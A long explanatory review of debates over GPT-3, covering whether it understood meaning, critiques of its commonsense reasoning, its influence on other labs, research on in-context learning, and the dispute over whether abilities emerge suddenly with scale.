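Connor Leahy, a machine-learning researcher, had a similar change of mind. According to *Common Deep Learning Critique “It’s just memorization”*, he used to believe that larger models just memorised more. Then he read that GPT-3 was trained only once on most of its text, yet showed knowledge of a wide range of topics, and concluded that it could learn a concept from a single encounter. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the same fact may appear on thousands of web pages, even if the model is trained on each page only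 once.

Leahy also argued, according to *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, that a sufficiently large language model could provide the world knowledge for an otherwise simple program that learns by trial and error. The program could use the model to predict the result of each action instead of trying everything in reality, so it might learn to do dangerous things very quickly. The argument requires the model's predictions to be true of the world as well as typical of what people write. These can differ. For example, a model trained on many thrillers may overestimate how often a spilled drink turns out to be poison.

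In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which appeared within weeks of the GPT-3 paper, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that no amount of training on linguistic form alone can teach a model meaning. They define form as the marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. A language model trains only on form, which they argue does not by itself reveal what it relates to.

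The 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU" uses a story about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. Two people, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, although it has never seen anything they talk about. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it does not know what a bear or a stick is.

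One reply is that GPT-3 had read far more than two people's small talk. The web contains a lot of advice about bears, and a person who has read it can help without having met a bear. Bender and Koller could answer that such a person already knows what most of the words refer to. The disagreement is therefore about whether the relations between words in a huge body of text carry enough information about the relations between things. For example, if towns that are close together tend to appear in the same sentences, a model could learn some geography without seeing a map. Philosophical argument alone can't settle how much a model can learn this way.

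Bender and Koller included a link to the outside world in their definition of meaning, so by that definition a model trained only on text lacks meaning however well it performs. Their conclusion could therefore be correct even if such a model were AGI in Morris and colleagues' sense, which concerns what a system can do. They did not claim that machines in general could never learn meaning, and they allowed that other kinds of training data, such as images, might help.

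In March 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Much of the paper is about the drawbacks of ever larger models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from the web. It also describes a language model as a system that strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. On this view, readers find the result coherent because they are used to text that somebody meant, and they supply the meaning themselves. This explains quite well why people could not tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones, despite the made-up details. It explains GPT-3's arithmetic less well, because a reader's interpretation cannot make a wrong sum right, and Brown and colleagues had found very few of their three-digit problems in the training text.

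### Marcus and Davis's tests

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, and computer scientist Ernest Davis looked for evidence of understanding in GPT-3's answers. In August 2020 they published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran their tests.

One of Marcus and Davis's prompts describes someone who pours a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. The mixture looks fine, and the person, who is very thirsty and can't smell anything because of a cold, drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis suggest that it wrote this because stories with such a build-up often end in death, and that a system that understood the situation would have worked out that the mixture is harmless. In another test, a lawyer finds a stain on his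 suit trousers and remembers that he owns an expensive bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, he wears the bathing suit to court.

They argued that a system which understands a situation should respond sensibly however one describes it. GPT-3 responded sensibly to some descriptions and absurdly to others, so they concluded that it did not understand and that nobody should trust it. They anticipated the reply that a better prompt would have produced the right answer. When they presented the juice problem as a multiple-choice question about dangerous and safe mixtures, GPT-3 did choose "safe". But a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. The new prompt also gave GPT-3 much more help, since it said that some mixtures were fine and offered only two options, so a guess would be right half the time.

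Critics objected to how Marcus and Davis had chosen the tests for *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). Marcus and Davis explain in the paper that they designed the prompts to be difficult. They first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered sensibly, without recording how many. Of the remaining 157 tests, they counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and they called these numbers "essentially meaningless". That description is fair, because if AI Dungeon had behaved exactly like GPT-3, this procedure would have left only failures, even if GPT-3 could answer 99 prompts out of 100.

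The full list also shows how much GPT-3's results depended on chance. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once with the software always choosing the most probable token and once with some randomness. For at least two of the six failures in the article, the other run succeeded. In one, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. The article published GPT-3's suggestion to saw the door in half, but in the other run GPT-3 suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

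These tests show that GPT-3 could fail badly on simple questions and could give both good and absurd answers to the same question, but they cannot show how often it failed. They add to the evidence that GPT-3 was too unreliable to work without supervision. They are weaker evidence that it knew nothing about tables and doors, because that would leave its good answers unexplained.

The argument resumed in 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander gave six of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and got four correct answers. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never decline. They ran 80 prompts, including ones that GPT-3 had got right in 2020, and counted 40 successes, or 50 per cent, compared with 45 per cent two years earlier. The answers had, however, become less bizarre and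 strayed less from the subject. The older model had correctly answered seven when asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, but the newer one answered five. Language models have since become far more reliable at questions like these.

### The API, the licence and other laboratories

GPT-3 could have changed what other people did regardless of how much it understood, but at first this seemed unlikely. OpenAI released the paper without a blog post or publicity campaign, and Branwen wrote that the announcement appeared to have "sunk almost without a trace".

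Interest grew after June 2020, when OpenAI announced an API that let outside programs send GPT-3 a prompt and receive its continuation. OpenAI admitted people from a waiting list, and during July they posted on Twitter many poems, imitation interviews and working web pages they had made with it. Most of them had never seen what a few lines of instructions could do. In March 2021 OpenAI reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and that it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. This is good evidence for the claim about method, since developers were building products by writing prompts, which nostalgebraist had thought nobody would do.

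In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which gave it access to the model itself, while other customers could only use the API. The licence shows that Microsoft thought GPT-3 was commercially valuable. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 changed Microsoft's plans, because Microsoft had already invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied the computers that trained GPT-3.

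Branwen asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment", as the United States had treated the first Soviet satellite, but he thought an arms race was unlikely. Google and DeepMind had the money and hardware, but he thought they lacked the conviction. DeepMind thought it would have to invent the components of intelligence one at a time and enlarge each one once it worked. For a while Branwen seemed to be right. On 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, he noted that nobody else had released a model of this type larger than the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG.

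The following year was different:

| Announced | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 200 billion |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion |
| May 2022 | OPT | Meta | 175 billion |

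Branwen had suggested watching whether organisations outside a short list of expected participants would join in. Huawei, Naver and AI21 Labs were not on his list. In October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes" to his old question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

Some of these models might have appeared without GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG, for example, continued two series, Megatron and Turing-NLG, that were already growing before it. But the first model in the table came eleven months after the GPT-3 paper, which left enough time to start work after reading it, and several are close enough to GPT-3 in size to suggest imitation. AI21 Labs also copied OpenAI's practice of selling access through an API. Among the large companies, Meta was most clearly responding to GPT-3, because its researchers said they had built OPT to roughly match GPT-3's size and performance so that others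 could study such a model.

Leahy said GPT-3 was the reason for his own project. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, he said that he and some friends had joked in 2020 about building their own GPT-3 and then started to do it. Their group, EleutherAI, assembled and published 825 gigabytes of text. Google lent them specialised chips, but these were not enough for a model of that size, and in December 2020 the cloud company CoreWeave offered them hardware. Leahy wanted an open model partly for safety research, because OpenAI did not let outsiders examine GPT-3 and he found that smaller models did not show the behaviour he wanted to study. The largest model the group released, in February 2022, had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

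This is direct evidence of GPT-3's influence. It supports the claim that GPT-3 led others to build very large language models sooner than they otherwise would have, though how much sooner is unknown.

### Forecasts of AGI

There is less evidence that GPT-3 changed when people expected AGI. Chalmers wrote in July 2020 that the timelines were getting shorter, but gave no dates. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post wrote that GPT-3 had raised their confidence from 60 to 90 per cent that language models could be scaled up, and their probability of some kind of transformative AI within five years from about 20 to 30 per cent. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The commenter added that GPT-3 had changed their gut feeling more than their estimates.

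The forecasts researchers gave in surveys changed very little. In 2016 the research project AI Impacts and its collaborators asked machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers put the chance at 50 per cent by 2061. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2059.

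## Whether GPT-3 learns from examples in the prompt: research from 2021 on

The claim that GPT-3 was general rests largely on in-context learning. If GPT-3 can work out a new task from a few examples, it has at least a weak form of what Chollet calls intelligence. But the examples may only tell it which familiar task the user wants, in which case it is limited to the tasks it learned in pretraining, though there may be many of them. Brown and colleagues could not tell which was happening, and nostalgebraist had suggested testing GPT-3 on invented kinds of arithmetic. From 2021 on, researchers ran related experiments, changing the examples in ways that should greatly affect a model that learns from them.

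Here is a simple prompt of the kind they used:

```
A joy from start to finish. = positive
I left after half an hour. = negative
The best film I have seen this year. =
```

One possibility is task recognition. GPT-3 can already tell praise from complaint because it was trained on a huge number of reviews, so the examples only indicate that it should make this distinction and answer with one of two words. The other is task learning, where GPT-3 learns the rule from the examples. Both explanations predict the answer "positive", so ordinary benchmark scores cannot distinguish them, but tests that use wrong, swapped or nonsense labels in the examples can.

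### Recognising a familiar task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked out the recognition account mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their example, the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word.

Their explanation starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A page that begins as a short biography usually continues as one, so a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading in order to predict the next token well. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept. A prompt is an odd sort of document, but the model can infer a concept from it in the same way. If there is a list of possible concepts $c$, the prediction is a weighted average over them:

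$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose there are only two concepts, biographies that give a nationality after the name and biographies that give an occupation, and that they start out equally likely. If each example is six times as probable under the first concept, the odds in its favour are 36 to 1 after two examples, or about 97 per cent. If "Polish" has a probability of 0.8 under the first concept and 0.05 under the second, its overall probability is

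$$0.97 \times 0.8 + 0.03 \times 0.05 \approx 0.78$$

Without examples, the probability of the answer would be about 0.43. The examples contain no information about Marie Curie, but they make the answer much more likely because they show which kind of fact to supply.

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a predictor becomes as accurate as possible as the number of examples grows. This holds even though prompts do not look like normal text, since a real biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". But the proof assumes that the right concept is among those underlying the training text. It therefore explains how a model could recognise a task, but not what happens when the task is really new.

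They also generated a small artificial training text with hidden concepts in it. Models trained on this text could learn in context, and the hidden concepts were crucial to this ability. Larger models made better use of examples even when their loss on the training text was the same, which is another reason not to infer abilities from the loss. In some settings, examples made the models perform worse, as a single example had done for GPT-3 on LAMBADA. The artificial text was far simpler than the web, so these results make recognition a plausible explanation of how GPT-3 uses examples but don't confirm it.

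### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six real models, from 774 million parameters up to the original GPT-3. They used 26 datasets in which the model picks an answer from a list, such as judging the sentiment of a text or choosing the right ending for a sentence. Because of the cost, they ran GPT-3 on only six of the datasets. Each prompt contained 16 examples. In one condition the labels were correct, and in another the researchers drew each label at random from the possible answers.

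With random labels, almost all the models lost between 0 and 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions, and the models still usually did better than with no examples. A system that relied on the pairs to learn the task should have done very badly with random labels.

Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the examples, using smaller models such as GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters:

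| Change to the examples | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| Random sentences from elsewhere in place of the task's own texts | 3 to 16 points lower |
| Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower when the model predicts the label from the text |
| Texts without labels, or labels without texts | About as bad as no examples, or worse |

So the examples helped mainly by showing what the texts looked like, which answers were possible and how to lay out a reply. Adding more than about eight examples made little difference, which also fits the idea that the model recognizes a task, because it needs few examples to identify a familiar format. Min and colleagues conclude that the models do not seem to learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up from the examples how inputs correspond to labels, but that they do if it means adapting to the texts, the answers and the format.

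This is good evidence that GPT-3 did not need the correct labels on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it could not have used them. Sentiment and sentence completion are familiar tasks, and a model that can already do one would do better to ignore labels that follow no pattern. A person who saw those 16 film reviews with random labels might ignore them too. The averages also hide some large effects. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news when the labels were random, and nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

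### Swapped labels and nonsense labels

Swapping the labels makes a better test, because the examples then follow a consistent rule that contradicts what the model already knows. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) labelled every positive review "negative" and vice versa, and did the same for other tasks with two possible answers. They gave each model 16 examples per answer and scored the test questions against the original, correct answers. A model that ignores the swap should score as well as it does with correctly labelled examples, while one that follows it should score below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

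The score of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. If it answered each question either as before or with its usual answer reversed, it must have reversed about 84 per cent of its answers, because

$$0.16 \times 90.3 + 0.84 \times 9.7 \approx 22.6$$

The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about the level of guessing. The swapped examples cancelled what these models knew about the task but did not replace it with the opposite rule. This result qualifies Min and colleagues' finding. GPT-3 was influenced by the labels when they formed a consistent pattern, but its previous knowledge kept it from fully following that pattern.

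Wei and colleagues attribute the difference between models to size. The best evidence comes from Google's PaLM, which they tested in three sizes with the same training data. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored as low as 31 per cent when the labels were swapped. The comparison between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 is less clear, because OpenAI had not published the later model's size and had trained it differently. Training did affect PaLM's results. The versions that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions never scored below chance, so this fine-tuning made them less likely to follow a rule that contradicted the labels' usual meaning.

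The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so a model could not get the answer from the meaning of the labels and had to use the pairs. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost more. The researchers count GPT-3 among the small models because it behaved like them. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM with 8 or 62 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but the largest version did much better. On easier tasks, such as classifying film reviews, even small models beat guessing.

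Neither account fully explains this last result. A model that answers "foo" after a good review must have learned from the prompt that "foo" goes with praise, because its training text doesn't connect the two. But it could already tell praise from criticism, so it only had to learn a new name for that distinction. This is a modest kind of learning, though people learn much of their vocabulary in a second language the same way.

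Tests on other models also show that labels matter. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse when the labels in their examples were swapped, at least on tasks they could already do. However, in-context learning also depends on things that should be irrelevant to a rule. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that the order of the examples and the template for writing them out affect performance in various models. Reordering the examples doesn't change the information they contain about the rule, so a reliable learner should reach the same conclusion each time.

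### Learning a rule that was not in the training data

The strongest evidence that a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, can learn something new from its prompt comes from models trained without any text. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of numbers. Each sequence contained inputs and outputs of a linear function, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers chose new random weights for every sequence, and the model had to predict the output for a new input.

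With two input numbers, for example, a sequence might show that (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives −2. The weights must then be 3 and −2, so (2, 1) gives 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. Garg and colleagues used 20 input numbers. After training, the model's predictions on new functions were nearly as accurate as those of least squares, the standard method for fitting such functions. The model could not have done this by storing the functions it had seen, because with 20 weights even the closest one would usually be a poor match.

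So a transformer can work out a rule from its examples with no change to its parameters. This does not show that GPT-3 does so, since Garg and colleagues trained their model for this purpose. They also trained it only on linear rules, so it only had to find the weights. Xie and colleagues' account can describe this too, if each possible set of weights is treated as a concept. Recognition and learning then look like two ends of a scale. Choosing between two known tasks is recognition, but most people would use the word "learning" for identifying one function out of infinitely many, most of which were not in the training data.

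How far a model can go along this scale seems to depend on how varied its training is. Dong and colleagues report a finding by Raventós and colleagues that models handle unseen tasks well only once their training tasks are diverse enough. Another survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), describes experiments in which transformers generalised to classes of function absent from their training. GPT-3's training text was diverse, but nobody has counted the tasks in it.

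### Induction heads

Researchers have also looked inside transformers for the parts that make in-context learning possible. The best-known candidate is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An attention head is a part of a transformer that, for each token, selects some of the earlier tokens and copies information from them. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If the text so far has the form A B … A, it makes B more likely as the next token.

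Suppose a story contains the invented name "Zorbal Quint", and some sentences later the word "Zorbal" appears again. If each word is one token, the process has three steps:

1. In an early layer, a different attention head records at each token which token came just before it. The network's information about "Quint" now includes the fact that it followed "Zorbal".
2. When the model reaches the second "Zorbal", the induction head, which is in a later layer, searches the earlier text for a token that followed "Zorbal". It finds "Quint".
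3. The head copies "Quint" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The model's parameters contain a procedure that works for any pair of tokens, so they don't have to connect these two names. The model can therefore use a fact that has appeared only once, in its prompt.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period of training, and that during the same period models become much better at using earlier text. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced this ability. The evidence for larger models was weaker, because it mostly showed that the two changes happened together.

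Literal copying would not help GPT-3 much, since a new film review, for example, rarely repeats an old one. But Olsson and colleagues also found heads that respond to looser matches, such as a phrase and its translation. A head of that kind could match a new review to a similar earlier one and copy the earlier label, even if the label is "foo". The mechanism would then combine a similarity that the model learned in pretraining with a label from the prompt, which fits the results with nonsense labels rather well.

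### The dispute over analogies

Picking a label is a narrow test of reasoning. Psychologists are more likely to test how well a person handles new problems with analogies, in which the person must find a rule in one case and apply it to another. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with people, mostly university students, on four kinds of analogy. The prompts contained no solved problems, but each problem included the information needed to work out its rule.

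They wrote one set, the digit matrices, for the study, modelling it on Raven's matrices, a widely used intelligence test with shapes. Each problem is a grid of numbers with the last one missing. An easy one might have the rows 2 4 6, 1 3 5 and 4 6 _, where the answer is 8. Harder ones combine up to three rules. The letter strings resemble the puzzles Mitchell tried on GPT-3 in 2020. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, then i j k l should change to i j k m.

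| Test | People | GPT-3 compared with them |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | 40 students | Better: 1.88 times the odds of a correct answer |
| Letter strings | 57 students | Better: 1.76 times the odds |
| Word analogies, in four sets | Several groups | As good or better on three sets, slightly worse on one |
| Choosing the more analogous of two stories | 54 students | Worse: 0.37 times the odds |

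An odds ratio of 1.88 means that if students got 60 per cent of the matrices right, GPT-3 would get about 74 per cent right. Some students did better than GPT-3, and one solved every matrix. GPT-3 also failed to use an analogy to solve a practical problem, taken from a study of children, about moving gumballs between two bowls. It could match the elements of the problem with those of a similar story, but its solutions made no mechanical sense.

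The "GPT-3" in this study was text-davinci-003, a 2022 version that OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback. Webb and colleagues did not get their main results from the original 2020 model, though they found that earlier versions did well on some of the tests.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, doubted that the letter strings were new to GPT-3, because websites discuss such puzzles. They changed the problems by shuffling the alphabet, with the new order shown in the prompt, and by using steps of two letters instead of one. If the shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n, then x y l k changes to x y l b, because b comes two places after k. By the same rule, w b f z should change to w b f n.

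Hodel and West gave the problems to 121 students and to the same version of GPT-3. The students did about as well as on the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 got less than 10 per cent right on four of the six types of problem. It stayed close to its earlier level only when it had to sort letters or remove a repeated one, neither of which requires finding a new letter in the alphabet. They conclude that GPT-3's success with the ordinary alphabet came from its training data.

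Mitchell and Martha Lewis also used shuffled alphabets in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They too found that GPT models did worse with these than with the normal alphabet. To check that the models understood the set-up, they asked which letter comes before or after a given letter in the shuffled alphabet, and the models generally answered correctly.

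Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled problems test counting as well as analogy. Moving two places along an unfamiliar alphabet requires finding a letter's position in a list, and language models are bad at that. They tested GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, with and without the ability to write and run small programs. GPT-4 did clearly worse than about 200 people recruited online when it couldn't run programs, but about as well as them when it could. It used the programs only to find the positions of letters. The results were nearly the same with a second shuffled alphabet that the researchers made up.

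GPT-4 did "about as well" by answering 70 of the 120 problems correctly. It got nine out of ten problems wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a step of two, because it didn't use a program to measure the step. Of its 50 errors, 23 followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar proportion among people's errors.

The reply shows that a failure on shuffled alphabets need not be a failure to see the analogy, at least for GPT-4. It is a much weaker defense of GPT-3, which Webb and colleagues did not retest. Lewis and Mitchell's check also makes counting a less complete explanation, since models that can name the next letter should be able to solve the problems with steps of one. Perhaps they lose this ability when it is only one part of a longer problem. Whether the weakness is in counting or in analogy matters to psychologists, but it matters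 less to the claim about generality, because the students needed no program to handle a new alphabet.

Hodel and West's explanation is also incomplete. It accounts for the letter strings but not for the digit matrices, which Webb and colleagues had made up and on which GPT-3 did better than the average student. Individual rules, such as counting up in twos, must have appeared many times in the training text, though the particular combinations probably did not. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the matrices with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose parameters are public, and confirmed the main effects, so the result does not depend on some peculiarity of OpenAI's training. Later systems have also come close to the maximum score on Chollet's original ARC puzzles.

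### Research in 2025

Recent work mostly treats recognition and learning as processes that can occur in the same model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) looks for each in particular attention heads. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from artificial data to large models. It combines the effect of examples with that of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by directly altering its internal activity.

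Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied when a model forms an internal representation of a new task. They looked for patterns of activity that, when transferred to another copy of the model, let the copy do the task without seeing the full prompt. Throughout the prompt, they could detect which task the model was processing, but the transferable patterns appeared only at certain tokens and sometimes covered only part of the task. A model may therefore represent what kind of task it faces well before it forms the representation it needs to do the task. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that examples simply switch on a complete skill, although the model might still be assembling the skill from familiar parts.

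### What survives of the claim about generality

The claim that GPT-3 was broad does not depend on which account is right. One fixed model could do many tasks for people who had not trained it, and a developer who wants to sort reviews has no reason to care whether the model learned to do so during training or from the prompt. If anything, Min and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-3 was broader than its scores without examples indicated, because it had abilities that an instruction alone did not bring out.

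The claim that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks has weaker support. GPT-3 could use a made-up word and remove symbols from a word, and swapping the labels in its examples had some effect on its answers, so recognizing familiar tasks doesn't fully explain its performance. But its clearest successes recombined things that were common in its training text, and the best evidence of learning comes from later models or from small ones that researchers trained to learn from examples. By Chollet's definition, GPT-3's few-shot scores therefore came mostly from its enormous experience and only in small part from efficient learning.

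GPT-3 did not retain anything it learned from a prompt once the prompt was gone. In one of Webb and colleagues' tests, it read a story about a general who divides his army to capture a fortress, then solved a medical problem by suggesting that several weak rays be aimed at a tumour from different directions. When the story was no longer in the prompt, GPT-3 went back to the different answer it had given before reading it. A person who learns a job from a few examples can build on them the next day, which is a large part of what employers mean by being able to learn.

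## Whether new abilities appeared suddenly with size: the dispute from 2022 on

People who call GPT-3 a qualitative shift usually mean that a larger model could suddenly do something smaller ones could not. GPT-3's arithmetic looked like an example. The 13-billion-parameter version got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions right, while the full model got 80 per cent right. In July 2021 nostalgebraist, who thought that larger models mostly did the same things more reliably, called arithmetic the only case he knew of in which scaling had suddenly produced a new ability. That November he added a correction noting that early results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers, included two tasks that models suddenly began to manage at around 100 billion parameters.

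### Abilities that only larger models had

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave such cases a name and a definition. An ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. For tasks given in a prompt, this means that accuracy stays near chance over a range of sizes and then rises well above it. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the results of smaller models. Their list includes several from the GPT-3 family:

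| Task | Models | Size at which the ability appears |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion |
| WiC, same word, same meaning? | PaLM | 540 billion |

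Newer models have long since overtaken all of these. MMLU is the best example from GPT-3, because three smaller versions did no better than guessing and the full model clearly did better. The first row is a weaker example, because Wei and colleagues date three-digit arithmetic to the 13-billion-parameter model, which got most of these sums wrong. The date therefore depends on how much success counts as having the ability.

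New abilities depended on more than size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 scored near chance, while a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance even though its training used slightly less computing power. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and design changes as possible reasons.

### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability $p^4$, and it gets $4(1-p)$ digits wrong on average.

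| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.4 |

The model improves by the same amount at every step, and the number of wrong digits falls evenly. But a researcher who counts only perfect answers sees scores near zero in the first two rows and then a steep rise.

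Schaeffer and colleagues connect this with the scaling laws. If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, the chance of getting a token right is $e$ to the power of minus that loss. For an answer of $L$ tokens,

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \exp\left(-L\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}\right)$$

where $c$ and $a$ are positive constants. Nothing in this formula jumps, but the curve stays near zero for longer when $L$ is larger. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that a model's errors on different tokens are not really independent, and use the formula only as an approximation.

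Multiple-choice tests have a different problem. On a question with two options, a model gets no marks if it gives the right answer a probability of 49 per cent, but full marks if it gives it 51 per cent.

To show that scoring alone can have this effect, Schaeffer and colleagues also produced "emergent" abilities on purpose. They trained small networks of different sizes to read handwritten digits, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. When they gave the same networks credit only for reading a whole batch of up to ten digits without a mistake, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as size increased.

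nostalgebraist had noticed something similar in 2021. OpenAI researchers had reported that models with about 100 million parameters think every US president is George Washington. He gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents and looked at how they ranked the possible next names. The smaller ones rarely put the right president first, but they often had him in their top ten.

### GPT-3's arithmetic with a graded score

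Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They used the four models OpenAI then sold access to, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

First they rescored the models' existing answers, replacing accuracy with token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. The models had seemed to acquire the longer sums suddenly when scored on accuracy, but their results improved steadily with size when scored on edit distance.

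Then they measured accuracy again with many more test problems. A short test will usually miss a very low success rate. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90 per cent of the time. With the extra problems, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

This is good evidence that the smaller models had some ability at arithmetic that the original scores did not show, but weaker evidence that the ability grew smoothly. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and the 13-billion-parameter model was not among the four. Almost any rise between those two points would look smooth on a graph, because there is nothing between them.

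Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities Wei had listed for BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scores, exact match or multiple choice. This would be stronger evidence if they had also reported how many of the tasks with smooth curves used the same two scores.

The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities seem to be artefacts, not that language models cannot have any. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

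### Two replies

One reply is that people often need exact answers. An invoice total with three of its four digits right is still wrong. Edit distance can also be a strange measure of progress, since 4,251 and 9,250 get the same score when the correct total is 4,250. Similarly, Wei and colleagues consider an exact match the only sensible test for unscrambling words. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score may depend on what people want. A jump in exact answers can therefore be a real change for the user, but it doesn't show that anything sudden happened inside the model, which may have improved gradually.

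The other reply is that some jumps remain when researchers change the scoring method. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks fell at model sizes where accuracy was still near chance, which supports the scoring explanation. But three tasks still showed a jump under scores that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that two of those scores, BLEU and ROUGE, can rise sharply when a model's error rate falls only a little.

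The sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks are harder to explain away. On three of these tasks, the loss on the wrong answers fell together with the loss on the right one, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses separated only at about the model size where accuracy rose. Until then, a smoothly falling loss did not mean that the models were getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

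Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, provided the best evidence for a real threshold. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 tasks. Models of different sizes did about equally well at the same pretraining loss. On eight tasks, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

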